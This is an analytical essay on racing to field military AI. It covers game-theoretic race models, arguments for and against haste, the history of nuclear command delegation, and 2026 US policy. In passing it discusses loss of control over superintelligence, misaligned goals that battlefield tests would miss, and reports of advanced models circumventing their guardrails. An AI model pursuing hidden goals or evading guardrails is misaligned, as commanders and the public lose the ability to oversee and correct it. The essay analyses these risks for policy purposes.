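Economists and AI researchers have mostly modelled a different contest, in which whoever builds a powerful AI first wins. The best-known model is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so a team can make up for weak capability by being less careful. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

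A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. If nobody knows any team's capability, each team chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that fraction is 1 or more.

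The table applies their formulas to the case μ = 1, in which abandoning all precautions is worth as much as the largest possible difference in capability.

| Teams and enmity | Chance of disaster if no capabilities are known | If each team knows only its own | If all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
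| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The pattern in these percentages is more informative than their exact values, which are not forecasts because nobody knows how to measure μ or e. Less enmity always reduces the danger. More teams usually increase it, but they can reduce it if capability matters enough and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

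Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak, or knows that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut precautions sharply. When capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. A team that leads by 0.3 against a bitter enemy (e = 1) therefore accepts a 70% chance of disaster. This result depends partly on the rule that the highest score always wins. If a small lead only improved a team's odds, teams would gain less by cutting safety to get slightly ahead.

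*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which two states gradually learn more about a risky technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A close race is often the most dangerous kind, because a trailing state holds back until it has caught up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or it has little chance of winning. But if hostility is intense and the trailing state is fairly capable, it gambles on a technology it does not understand. The leader may then deploy early too, to end the race before its rival causes a disaster. In that case, the risk falls if the trailing state catches up, because it can then compete less recklessly.

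Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the total risk, because states become willing to use versions they would have avoided. The same thing can happen in the two-state model. At a 10% chance of war and r = 5, both states may wait and lose nothing. If engineers reduce r to 3, which is below pG, both states field their systems and each loses 6. This is a poor reason to stop safety research, since bringing r close to zero would make the loss trivial, and states that are already fielding systems benefit from any reduction.

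### How fielding differs from building

In these models of a race to build AI, the first to finish wins everything, whereas fielding has no set endpoint. Armed forces can field a system in one unit or in fifty, restrict what it may do, and replace it a year later. Any advantage they gain is usually temporary, as Ukrainian and Russian drone makers have found. Much of that advantage is useful only if war comes, which is why p appears in the two-state model but not in *Racing to the Precipice*. *Safety Not Guaranteed* is closer to the military choice because its states decide when to deploy as well as what to develop, but it still assumes that one successful deployment can settle the contest.

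The risks also differ. In a race to build AI, only the winner's system can cause the disaster. When two rivals both field AI, either system can fail, and the two can also react to each other. But most failures of fielded systems are small. If a drone hits the wrong truck, the game continues and the drone's owner can learn from the mistake. The average r for military AI may therefore be low, even if r is very high for a few of the systems given the most power.

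A developer that skips precautions may finish sooner, but an army that skips tests may get a weapon that does not work. If early systems worked in only 40% of wars, pG would fall from 4 to 1.6 in the 10% case and pD from 10 to 4. Both would then be below r, so both states would wait. Commanders thus have a selfish reason to test for reliability, but much less of one to look for a misaligned goal that does not affect the system's performance in battle.

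### The argument that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, respond to proposals that the United States should race China to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The case for racing rests on the assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions but argue that these make the race too dangerous.

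A nuclear-armed rival that saw such an advantage approaching would have reason to attack the data centres before the project was complete. If it could steal the technology instead, the leader would lose its advantage. Loss of control would also be a bigger problem, because a system that could overwhelm a superpower's armed forces could overwhelm its makers, and the very fast progress needed for a decisive lead would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have enormous power over their fellow citizens, which would make a coup easier. In the two-state model, anyone who assumes a huge G and D for superintelligence must also accept a large r.

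Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, a term they take from the political scientist Robert Jervis's 1978 article on cooperation under the security dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should therefore hold back unless it is almost 90% sure that its rival is racing, whereas the threshold in the drone example was one in six. The threshold is higher here because a state that races while its rival holds back loses 8 points, compared with only 1 in the drone example. They argue that verification can be far from perfect because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race, but this is true only if racing alone is also much worse than mutual restraint.

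They also show how a government could end up racing anyway. Suppose US leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they do not. If they consider Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, they will build it. But the 20% depends partly on what China expects the United States to do, so credible restraint could lower it.

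This hopeful conclusion applies less well to military AI in general. A superintelligence project would need huge data centres visible to satellites, and would be distinct from ordinary economic activity. Katzke and Futerman themselves think that arms control for all AI is unlikely to succeed, because its military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable. Decision-support software and drone guidance both have this problem.

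Rendall and colleagues put more weight on how a race changes the chance of war. They name three risks: a rival may win, the race may cause a war, and people may lose control of the AI. Competition could speed up the automation of military decisions, perhaps including nuclear ones, and leave less time to think in a crisis. It could also make the balance of power so unclear that two states go to war, each believing it will win. On this view, p depends partly on the race, so a state that fields early to prepare for war may make that war more likely.

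In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made a popular argument for racing, that the United States should build a healthy lead and then use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack before the lead was secure, and that Washington might not use the lead for safety. They see little sign that the current US administration would. They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence at all, and fear that American talk of a race could start one. The same can happen in the two-state model at a 10% chance of war, where a false belief that the rival is about to field its system is enough to make both states field theirs.

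### The argument that delay is the greater danger

The opposing view starts from the claim that a rival will not wait. In *Beyond Belief*, Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, argue that the United States must lead in "empowered military AI", meaning systems that make lethal decisions independently. They expect such systems to surpass human commanders, and give three reasons why Russia and China will want them. Both countries have shrinking working-age populations. Their rulers may fear a coup and prefer machines to soldiers who could turn against them. Both countries also fear what the United States might do if it had such systems first.

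Hill and Gerras have little faith in moral objections, which have rarely stopped anyone from developing a weapon. They also think a person who must approve each decision will be too slow, and quote Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." They want arms control, but believe a country without the weapons will have no say in it.

If they are right about the rival, the two states cannot both end up waiting, and State A can only choose between −15 and −10. Waiting would halve the number of dangerous systems, but State A would lose the means to defend itself and would still suffer when the rival's untested AI goes wrong. Defeat may also do longer-lasting harm than a faulty system. An army can often repair the system, but a conquered country may never be able to recover, and it has no influence over how the victor uses AI afterwards. A government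 that takes its duty to protect its citizens seriously could therefore accept a considerable technical risk.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) support part of this case in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They consider AI-enabled weapons and the careful use of AI in command increasingly essential to military strength, and think a modern force without AI would be outmatched. They also think that inventing a technology first is not enough. Britain introduced the tank in the First World War, but Germany had overtaken it by the Second because it adopted tanks more systematically.

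Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a bid for a monopoly on superintelligence. They warn that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control, a level they consider appalling. For comparison, they note that during the Manhattan Project the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. In military matters, they think human approval matters more for attacks that could escalate a war than for every small engagement.

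Hill and Gerras do not defend early fielding either. They want rigorous simulated battles to show that empowered military AI is "better than the best" human experts, and they accept that decades of failure would show the sceptics were right. They mainly argue for starting development and testing sooner, which could reduce p without raising r because it shortens the period in which war might break out before the system is ready. The weakness of their tests is that a system could beat every human expert in simulation and still be misaligned, and Hill and Gerras do not explain how their benchmarks would reveal this.

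### What each side has to believe

The two sides mostly disagree about the sizes of r and D, and each side's argument holds only for certain values. Suppose a system's main danger is loss of control, and losing control would be exactly as bad as losing a war. A state should then field the system in answer to a rival only if the chance of losing control is lower than the chance of war. Accepting a 10% risk of losing control, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear officials might, would make sense only if war were more than 10% likely.

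If losing control could mean human extinction, many people would consider it far worse than defeat. If it is ten times worse and the chance of war is 10%, the acceptable risk of losing control falls to 1%. Compton's limit would be strict enough even if extinction were 30,000 times worse than defeat. Supporters of a race to superintelligence therefore have to believe that the technical risk is small, that war is very likely, or that defeat would be almost as bad as extinction.

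People who argue for racing usually emphasize D, the harm from falling behind, but a large D justifies fielding a system early only if the rival is fielding one or is likely to. Fielding against a rival that would otherwise wait requires a large G, and few people argue publicly for early fielding on the ground that their country could win a war with it. Without that argument, the case for early fielding depends on near certainty that the rival will field. Evidence of what China and Russia are actually doing therefore matters more than descriptions of how bad a defeat would be.

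The case for waiting depends on r being large, and for many weapons it is not. Software that steers a Ukrainian drone through the last kilometre of its flight can miss or kill a bystander, but people can quickly stop using it. Ukraine is already at war, so its p is 100%. With the values used above, fielding first would be a mistake only if r exceeded 40, and Ukraine should hold back while Russia fielded only if r exceeded 100. The case for waiting is stronger for software that plans a whole campaign or advises on nuclear weapons, because a failure could be catastrophic and, in peacetime, the chance that the system will be needed in the next year or two is much lower.

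They also need D to be bearable, and nuclear weapons may help with this. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even from superintelligent AI, though other analysts fear that AI could find hidden submarines and missile launchers. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that falls behind in AI might lose a regional war but would probably survive as a state. Taiwan has no such protection, so it could sensibly field a system that the United States should keep testing.

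## What do crises and shifting power add to the pressure?

Two states can be bitter rivals for decades without feeling a need to hurry. If both know that war is unlikely this year, that neither is about to overtake the other, and roughly what the other has built, each has time to finish its tests. In a volatile environment, they know none of this. Volatility raises p, the chance that war comes before a system is trustworthy, and changes what a state expects to lose by waiting, even if neither side has become more hostile.

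### Fear of being struck first

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how two sides that want to avoid a fight can still end up in one. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. It can start a fight wherever shooting first brings an advantage.

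The larger that advantage, the less suspicion it takes to start a war. Suppose a state loses 100 points if its rival strikes first, 40 if it strikes first itself, and nothing if neither strikes. If it waits, its expected loss is 100 points times the chance that its rival attacks, so it does better to strike once it puts that chance above 40%. If a more effective first strike cut its own loss to 20 points, that threshold would fall to 20%.

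Each side's fear of attack can also increase the other's. Say each leader will attack first if the chance of being attacked exceeds a threshold, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 20% to 80%, and neither knows the other's threshold. Each also sees some chance that the other will attack by mistake, perhaps after a false alarm. If that chance is 10%, even the most nervous leader waits. If it is 25%, the one in twelve leaders with thresholds below 25% will attack, and allowing for them raises the chance of an attack to 31%. More leaders would attack at 31%, which raises the chance to 39%, then 49%, 61% and 76%, until every leader has reason to attack. In this example, raising the chance of a mistaken attack from 10% to 25% turns a stable peace into a certain war.

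AI could make a mistaken attack more likely if armed forces relied on faulty warning software. It could also lower the thresholds for striking first, because a state that could track its enemy's mobile missiles and submarines would gain more by doing so. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes this danger but also gives reasons to doubt it. A truck carrying a missile can keep moving while the attacker relays the truck's position and the strike is on its way. Following submarines across an ocean would take better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better algorithms.

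Those obstacles may not last. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. The field would then make a century of progress by 2040, before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines had first deployed. The tenfold figure is an assumption rather than a forecast, but navies order submarines decades ahead and could not respond quickly if it came true.

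A state that fears a surprise attack can strike first, or it can make sure it could still strike back. The second policy is much safer for both sides, but it has to work even if the attack kills the state's leaders or cuts them off. Someone or something else must then be authorized to respond, so fear of a surprise attack can lead a cautious government to delegate that decision.

### Acting before a decline

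A state that does not expect an attack may still hurry if it expects to fall behind. The political scientist James Fearon set out the reasoning in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell developed it in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). War is wasteful, so some peaceful division of whatever two states are disputing should leave both better off than war would. But a rising state cannot bind itself to respect that division once it is stronger.

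Suppose two states dispute a territory that is worth 100 points to its holder in each of the next two decades. State A has a 70% chance of winning a war now but only a 30% chance in the second decade. A war takes 10 points from each side and permanently decides who holds the territory.

- If A fights now, it expects 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130.
- If A waits, B can offer it at most the whole territory for the first decade, worth 100. In the second decade B needs to offer only what A could then expect from fighting, which is 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20. A therefore gets at most 120.

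A attacks, although a deal could leave both sides better off. B expects only 50 points from a war now, so it would let A have 40 points in the second decade instead of 20. But A has no reason to believe a promise that B will later be strong enough to break. If A's chance of winning were going to fall only to 50%, waiting would be worth up to 140 points to A, and it would keep the peace. Powell's central result is that commitment problems of this kind cause war when the shift in power is large and rapid.

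A government that expects to lose its lead in military AI can slow its decline by fielding whatever systems it has. Because early fielding is less drastic than war, it can look like the moderate choice, although it worsens the security dilemma.

How much this matters depends on how large the shifts will be. Advantages in drone guidance have lasted only months in Ukraine, too short for anyone to start a war over them. A system that could disarm a nuclear power could be reason enough for war. Pruet and colleagues interviewed mostly senior national security leaders, and none was confident of predicting which kind of advantage AI will bring. History also gives reason to doubt the theory. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and knew it would end, but it did not attack the Soviet Union, even when some prominent Americans urged it to.

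### The missile gap

Governments often have to guess how fast a rival is advancing. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. That December, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged such fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

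American satellites began photographing Soviet territory in August 1960. By September 1961 the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. Historians now put the true figure at about four, fewer than the United States had.

The mistake affected how American forces operated as well as how many weapons the United States bought. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a history of American nuclear command for the Federation of American Scientists, says Sputnik and the supposed gap drove spending on warning radars, reconnaissance satellites and hardened communications. By the late 1950s the Strategic Air Command kept a significant part of its bomber fleet on alert, and in 1959 it put its first intercontinental missiles on limited alert. Forces on alert are harder to destroy on the ground, but keeping them on alert leaves leaders less time to find out that a warning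 is false.

Satellites could disprove the missile gap because launch sites are large and each can hold only a limited number of missiles. Software is much harder to observe, so a false belief about a rival's military AI might last longer than the four years that the belief in a missile gap did.

### The always/never dilemma

Nuclear command is the best historical case for studying how governments hand over authority under time pressure, because the stakes were extreme, warning times were short, and many of the American documents are now public.

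Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they order an attack and never to go off without such an order. The official terms, according to Hays, are "positive control" for the first requirement and "negative control" for the second. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver called this a dilemma because many measures that help with one requirement hurt the other. For example, requiring a code from the president stops a rogue officer from firing a weapon, but it also stops a loyal officer from firing it if the president is dead.

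Feaver expected governments to resolve the dilemma according to what they feared most. Leaders who fear a sudden attack and trust their officers tend to delegate authority, while those who fear their own officers keep it at the top, even if this makes retaliation less certain.

### Eisenhower's instructions and Kennedy's locks

In May 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower approved the first broad predelegation of American nuclear authority, which means permission given in advance to use nuclear weapons. Detailed instructions sent to senior commanders in 1959 allowed them to use the weapons in response to an attack if there was clearly no time for a decision by the president or a lawful successor. According to notes of his meetings, Eisenhower worried that someone further down the chain of command might do something foolish. The National Security Archive at George Washington University has published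 the declassified documents on predelegation.

President Kennedy inherited the arrangement. In January 1961 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Russian military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the president. Kennedy nevertheless left the instructions in force. President Lyndon Johnson narrowed them only in 1968, so that commanders would no longer answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons.

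Control over the weapons themselves tightened sooner. Members of Congress who toured NATO bases in late 1960 were alarmed to find American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft with very few American guards. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered permissive action links for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries. These locks prevent anyone without the code from arming a weapon. The Cuban missile crisis that October added to the pressure for central control. Hays reports that members of Kennedy's crisis committee felt at times that they were losing operational control of the nuclear forces.

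Officers resisted locks that they thought might prevent retaliation. The US Navy's missile submarines carried no such locks during the Cold War, because a submarine might lose contact with Washington just when it was needed. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force kept the codes on its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 to avoid any delay in a launch. The Air Force denies this. Britain still relies on a form of predelegation, in which each prime minister writes letters for submarine commanders to open if an attack has destroyed the government.

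### Perimeter and Petrov

In the early 1980s Soviet leaders feared that American missiles could kill them before they gave an order, so they built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), a history based partly on interviews and a Soviet official's papers, they considered a fully automatic system but settled on one that left the last step to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. The officers could act only if three conditions held: the General Staff had switched the system on, contact with the leadership had failed, and sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. They would then launch command rockets, which would fly over the country, transmitting firing orders to the surviving missiles.

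Experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it, as *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it, argued that it made war less likely because a leader who knew that retaliation was certain could wait to see whether a warning was real, instead of launching missiles before an attack could destroy them. This is a serious argument for some kinds of delegation, and it applies directly to Schelling's problem. But Perimeter did nothing to deter the United States, because the Soviet Union kept it secret.

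A Soviet false alarm showed the opposite danger. On the night of 26 September 1983, the Oko satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a malfunction. He later told Hoffman that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He also knew that the system had entered service with faults. That night, its sensors had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket exhaust.

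Petrov may not have prevented a war on his own. He had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation or noticed the small number of missiles themselves. But Soviet leaders were unusually afraid of an American attack that autumn, and a confident report from Petrov would have left them only minutes to decide.

American computers produced false warnings too. In 1979 a training tape fed a simulated attack into the live warning system, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip produced another false alarm. In response, Hays reports, the Pentagon called for independent confirmation from sensors that rely on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites. A fault in one kind of sensor is unlikely to appear in the other at the same time.

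### How far the nuclear record can reassure

Both superpowers delegated nuclear authority when they feared losing the ability to respond, and the United States later took part of it back. No unauthorised nuclear use followed. This is evidence against the views that delegation ends in disaster and that governments can never reclaim delegated authority.

The Cold War record is weaker evidence that delegation is safe. Eisenhower's instructions applied only if an attack came and the president was out of reach, and Perimeter applied only if nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. Neither condition was ever met, so nobody learned how commanders would have behaved. Decades without an accident show that the arrangements held in peacetime and in several crises, but they tell us very little about how the arrangements would have worked in a war.

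The recovery of authority was also slow, taking eleven years from Eisenhower's approval to Johnson's revision. It became easier during that time because the United States put missiles on submarines and built better communications, which gave it less reason to fear that a single strike would leave it unable to retaliate. The American case therefore doesn't show a government taking back authority while the original fear was still growing, which would be a harder and more relevant test.

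### An officer, a tripwire and a trained model

An AI system with delegated authority could respond to a situation that nobody had written a rule for, as a human officer can. It would also react instantly, like a tripwire, and would not hesitate out of fear or pity.

Some of the safeguards for officers would not carry over to AI systems. Armed forces screen the people who handle nuclear weapons and require two people to agree on critical steps. The two-person rule works because two officers seldom make the same mistake, but two copies of one AI model might well do so. Officers also have families and want to live, which gives them a reason to doubt an order to use nuclear weapons. Petrov drew on a general understanding of war when he questioned whether a real attack would involve only five missiles.

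A simple automatic device lacks that understanding, but engineers can at least list what will set it off. Hoffman could describe Perimeter's conditions in a sentence. A machine-learning model that judged whether a country was under attack would weigh many signals in ways its makers could not fully describe. It would also have to learn from simulated data because, as *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes, there is no large collection of real nuclear attacks to train on. It would therefore be most likely to make errors during a real attack.

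Using AI to combine data could also weaken the rule about independent sensors. If one model merged radar and infrared readings into a single judgement, a fault in the model could affect both, and an officer who saw only the result could not compare the readings. The officer would need separate access to each set and enough time to check them.

Delegation to AI may also be harder to notice. Eisenhower signed a document that his successors could find, argue over and amend. If a president comes to rely on a machine's summary of a crisis, there may be no such document and no date on which anyone decided to hand over authority.

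### AI in nuclear command

There is no public evidence that the United States, Russia or China has given an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2025 that a human would stay in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In a 2024 statement, China and the United States said that people must control that decision. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft left out a ban on using AI to select nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

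In 2019, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in War on the Rocks for going further. They proposed that the United States build its own "dead hand", because faster weapons were leaving presidents too little time to respond. Washington has not adopted the idea, but its position on less drastic uses of AI is less clear. In *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (2025), Michael Hirsh of Politico reported that the Pentagon supported human control over nuclear weapons. But Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told him that, as far as outsiders could tell, there was no standing guidance on whether and how AI should enter nuclear command. Hays likewise finds no explicit American decision to put AI at the critical points in the decision process.

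Less is known about Russia and China. Russia's rocket forces commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, and the former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to it in a quarrel with President Trump in July 2025. Neither remark shows that Perimeter uses AI. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. The Pentagon has reported that China is moving towards launching its missiles on warning of an attack, before enemy warheads arrive. That policy would make the reliability of Chinese warning software much more important, whether or not the software used AI.

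Accounts differ on how fast AI is spreading into the supporting systems. The Arms Control Association's editorial *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes all three countries as racing to add AI tools to nuclear command. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, find that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on intelligence, planning and office work. Work to protect nuclear networks from cyberattack continues. Scharre and Depp give more detail on the American case, while the editorial says little about what Russia or China has installed.

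People disagree partly because they draw the boundary of nuclear command in different places. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* includes intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support, because these could shape how leaders understand a crisis. An intelligence tool bought for conventional war would then affect nuclear decisions well before any question of launch, even though no one had approved it for that purpose.

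Early warning is the most delicate of these uses. American systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, expects AI to improve how they process, verify and present this information. If a model recognised a launch a minute sooner, or rejected a false signal that Oko would have reported as a launch, leaders would have more time to think. That benefit disappears if they use the extra minute to act sooner, or if the armed forces remove the officers who would have questioned the model's output. Lin (2025) considers AI less risky in tasks that leave time for human review, and a missile warning leaves very little time for it.

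AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate the launch decision to AI, and that the danger comes from arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed. This seems right for the largest nuclear powers. Leaders like to keep control of such weapons, and a state with submarines at sea gains little from an automatic response. States that doubt their forces would survive a first strike are more tempted to delegate. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as examples. A North Korean law of September 2022 already calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system. The law does not mention AI, and an officer with written orders could carry out the strike.

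## Are militaries really fielding AI faster than they can test it?

Rivalry may give a government good reasons to field AI early, but its armed forces may still be unable to do so. Steckler shows how slowly the American military changes with the example of the US Army's fitness test, which took twelve years to replace. In 2026 American leaders ordered their armed forces to field AI faster. The results vary widely by type of system, because an office can start using a chatbot in a day, while a new aircraft may need a decade of work.

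### Hegseth's strategy

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the American armed forces to become "AI-first". His strategy (Department of War, 2026) treats military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He judged that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

He did not define "alignment". If he meant it as AI researchers do, he was accepting some misalignment in exchange for speed. But officials also use the word for agreement between offices, and the sentence comes from a passage about learning speed and adoption rates. Either way, he judged delay to be the greater danger for military AI in general, without distinguishing software that drafts emails from software that plans attacks. In terms of the two-state model, he assumed r is low for every system.

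Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. He created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Officials must report how quickly they deploy AI, and future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. He also listed test and evaluation among the areas in which officials should eliminate "blockers". He probably saw testing itself as an obstacle, since the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", though he could have meant removing obstacles to testing.

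The 30-day target is demanding because a new model needs new tests. Steckler describes a "seesaw effect" in which fixing one fault creates others. For example, when engineers trained self-driving cars on crash data, the cars swerved so hard to avoid accidents that they caused more of them. Suppose that a developer releases a model every 90 days, the Pentagon deploys each one on day 30, and thorough testing takes 90 days from release. Each model would then be in use from day 30 to day 120, including 60 days before testing finished. If testing took 120 days, it would finish on the day the next model replaced the one being tested. Hegseth's orders allow the Pentagon to avoid this by testing models before their public release or by keeping new ones away from dangerous tasks for a while, but they don't require it to do either.

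The board cannot waive everything, because federal law requires field tests of weapons under realistic combat conditions. But in May 2025 the Pentagon cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74% and the office's budget by 80%, according to Steckler. Two former directors of testing warned that troops could end up with "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most".

### The president's memorandum

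The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, replaced a memorandum that President Biden had signed in October 2024. In it, Trump told national security agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to make sure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A system is controllable if people can monitor and correct it, and steerable if they can shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives. Steerability is close to what researchers call alignment, so Trump formally required something very like alignment five months after Hegseth had told commanders to tolerate "imperfect alignment".

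The memorandum also requires that no supplier be able to disable or degrade a system that American forces depend on, or change it substantially without the government's knowledge and approval. Trump issued this rule after the Pentagon quarrelled with the AI company Anthropic over limits on the use of its model, Claude. The rule protects soldiers from a supplier that withdraws its software during an operation. It also prevents the developer, who may understand a model's faults best, from switching off a dangerous model on its own initiative.

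Observers disagree about whether the memorandum makes American policy more careful. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a turn towards caution and links it partly to evidence that advanced models had circumvented their guardrails. EPIC, a privacy group, takes the opposite view in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) and considers the references to constitutional rights mere lip service. The two are mostly judging different parts of the text, since EPIC is concerned with civil liberties and Klare puts more weight on testing. Klare has a good case on testing, because Trump ordered "rigorous" measures, whereas Hegseth had seen testing as a source of delay.

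The deadlines are less reassuring, because the revised rules on autonomous weapons were due a month before the standard methods for testing AI. Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to revise the rules, and gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit the testing methods. He also asked for plans for an AI test range, but building one depends on money from Congress.

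### The rules on autonomous weapons

The rules that Trump wanted revised are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. An office that wants to develop an autonomous weapon must pass a demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption.

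The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. The new version calls for "rigorous" checks of hardware and software and "realistic" operational tests, and it requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, DefenseScoop reported. The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide developers, but it added few limits, according to Breaking Defense. The Pentagon can waive the senior review if it has an urgent military need. As of 2019, before the revision, no weapon had been required to go through the review.

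That could mean the United States had not tried to build weapons that needed review, or that generous exemptions and definitions let its weapons avoid it. The definitions do allow the second possibility. Just Security points out that some weapons capable of acting autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because policy restricts how operators may use them.

The revision of the directive was due in September 2026 and was still pending on 24 July. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since, or what it changes. Trump also wants the directive reviewed every year to keep up with AI, which could help officials correct weak rules but could also give them regular chances to relax strict ones. The directive is a departmental policy rather than a statute, so on paper the Barrier Removal Board might be able to waive parts of it regardless of the revision.

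Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the short deadline. In a June letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how the revised directive would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops. He also warned that an enemy might manipulate "hastily fielded systems" into causing an incident that led a foreign government to close its bases or airspace to American forces. Even a commander with no interest in AI safety could accept this argument against haste. Other senators want clearer rules without slowing adoption. The Arms Control Association reports that a draft defence bill the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June emphasises human judgment and responsibility, but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous weapons.

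### What China has bought and tested

China's People's Liberation Army is also buying AI on a large scale. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 contract notices from 2023 and 2024 related to military AI. State-owned arms makers and research institutes were the leading suppliers, but private companies and civilian universities won contracts too. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen PLA tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose AI models anyone can download.

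Reuters also described two products that used DeepSeek's models. The state arms maker Norinco had unveiled a military support vehicle that could drive itself at 50 km per hour. Researchers at a university in Xi'an said their planning system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they thought would take human planners 48 hours. Neither example shows that the PLA has fielded such a system. A tender shows only what an office wants to buy, and a fast planning system may still produce bad plans.

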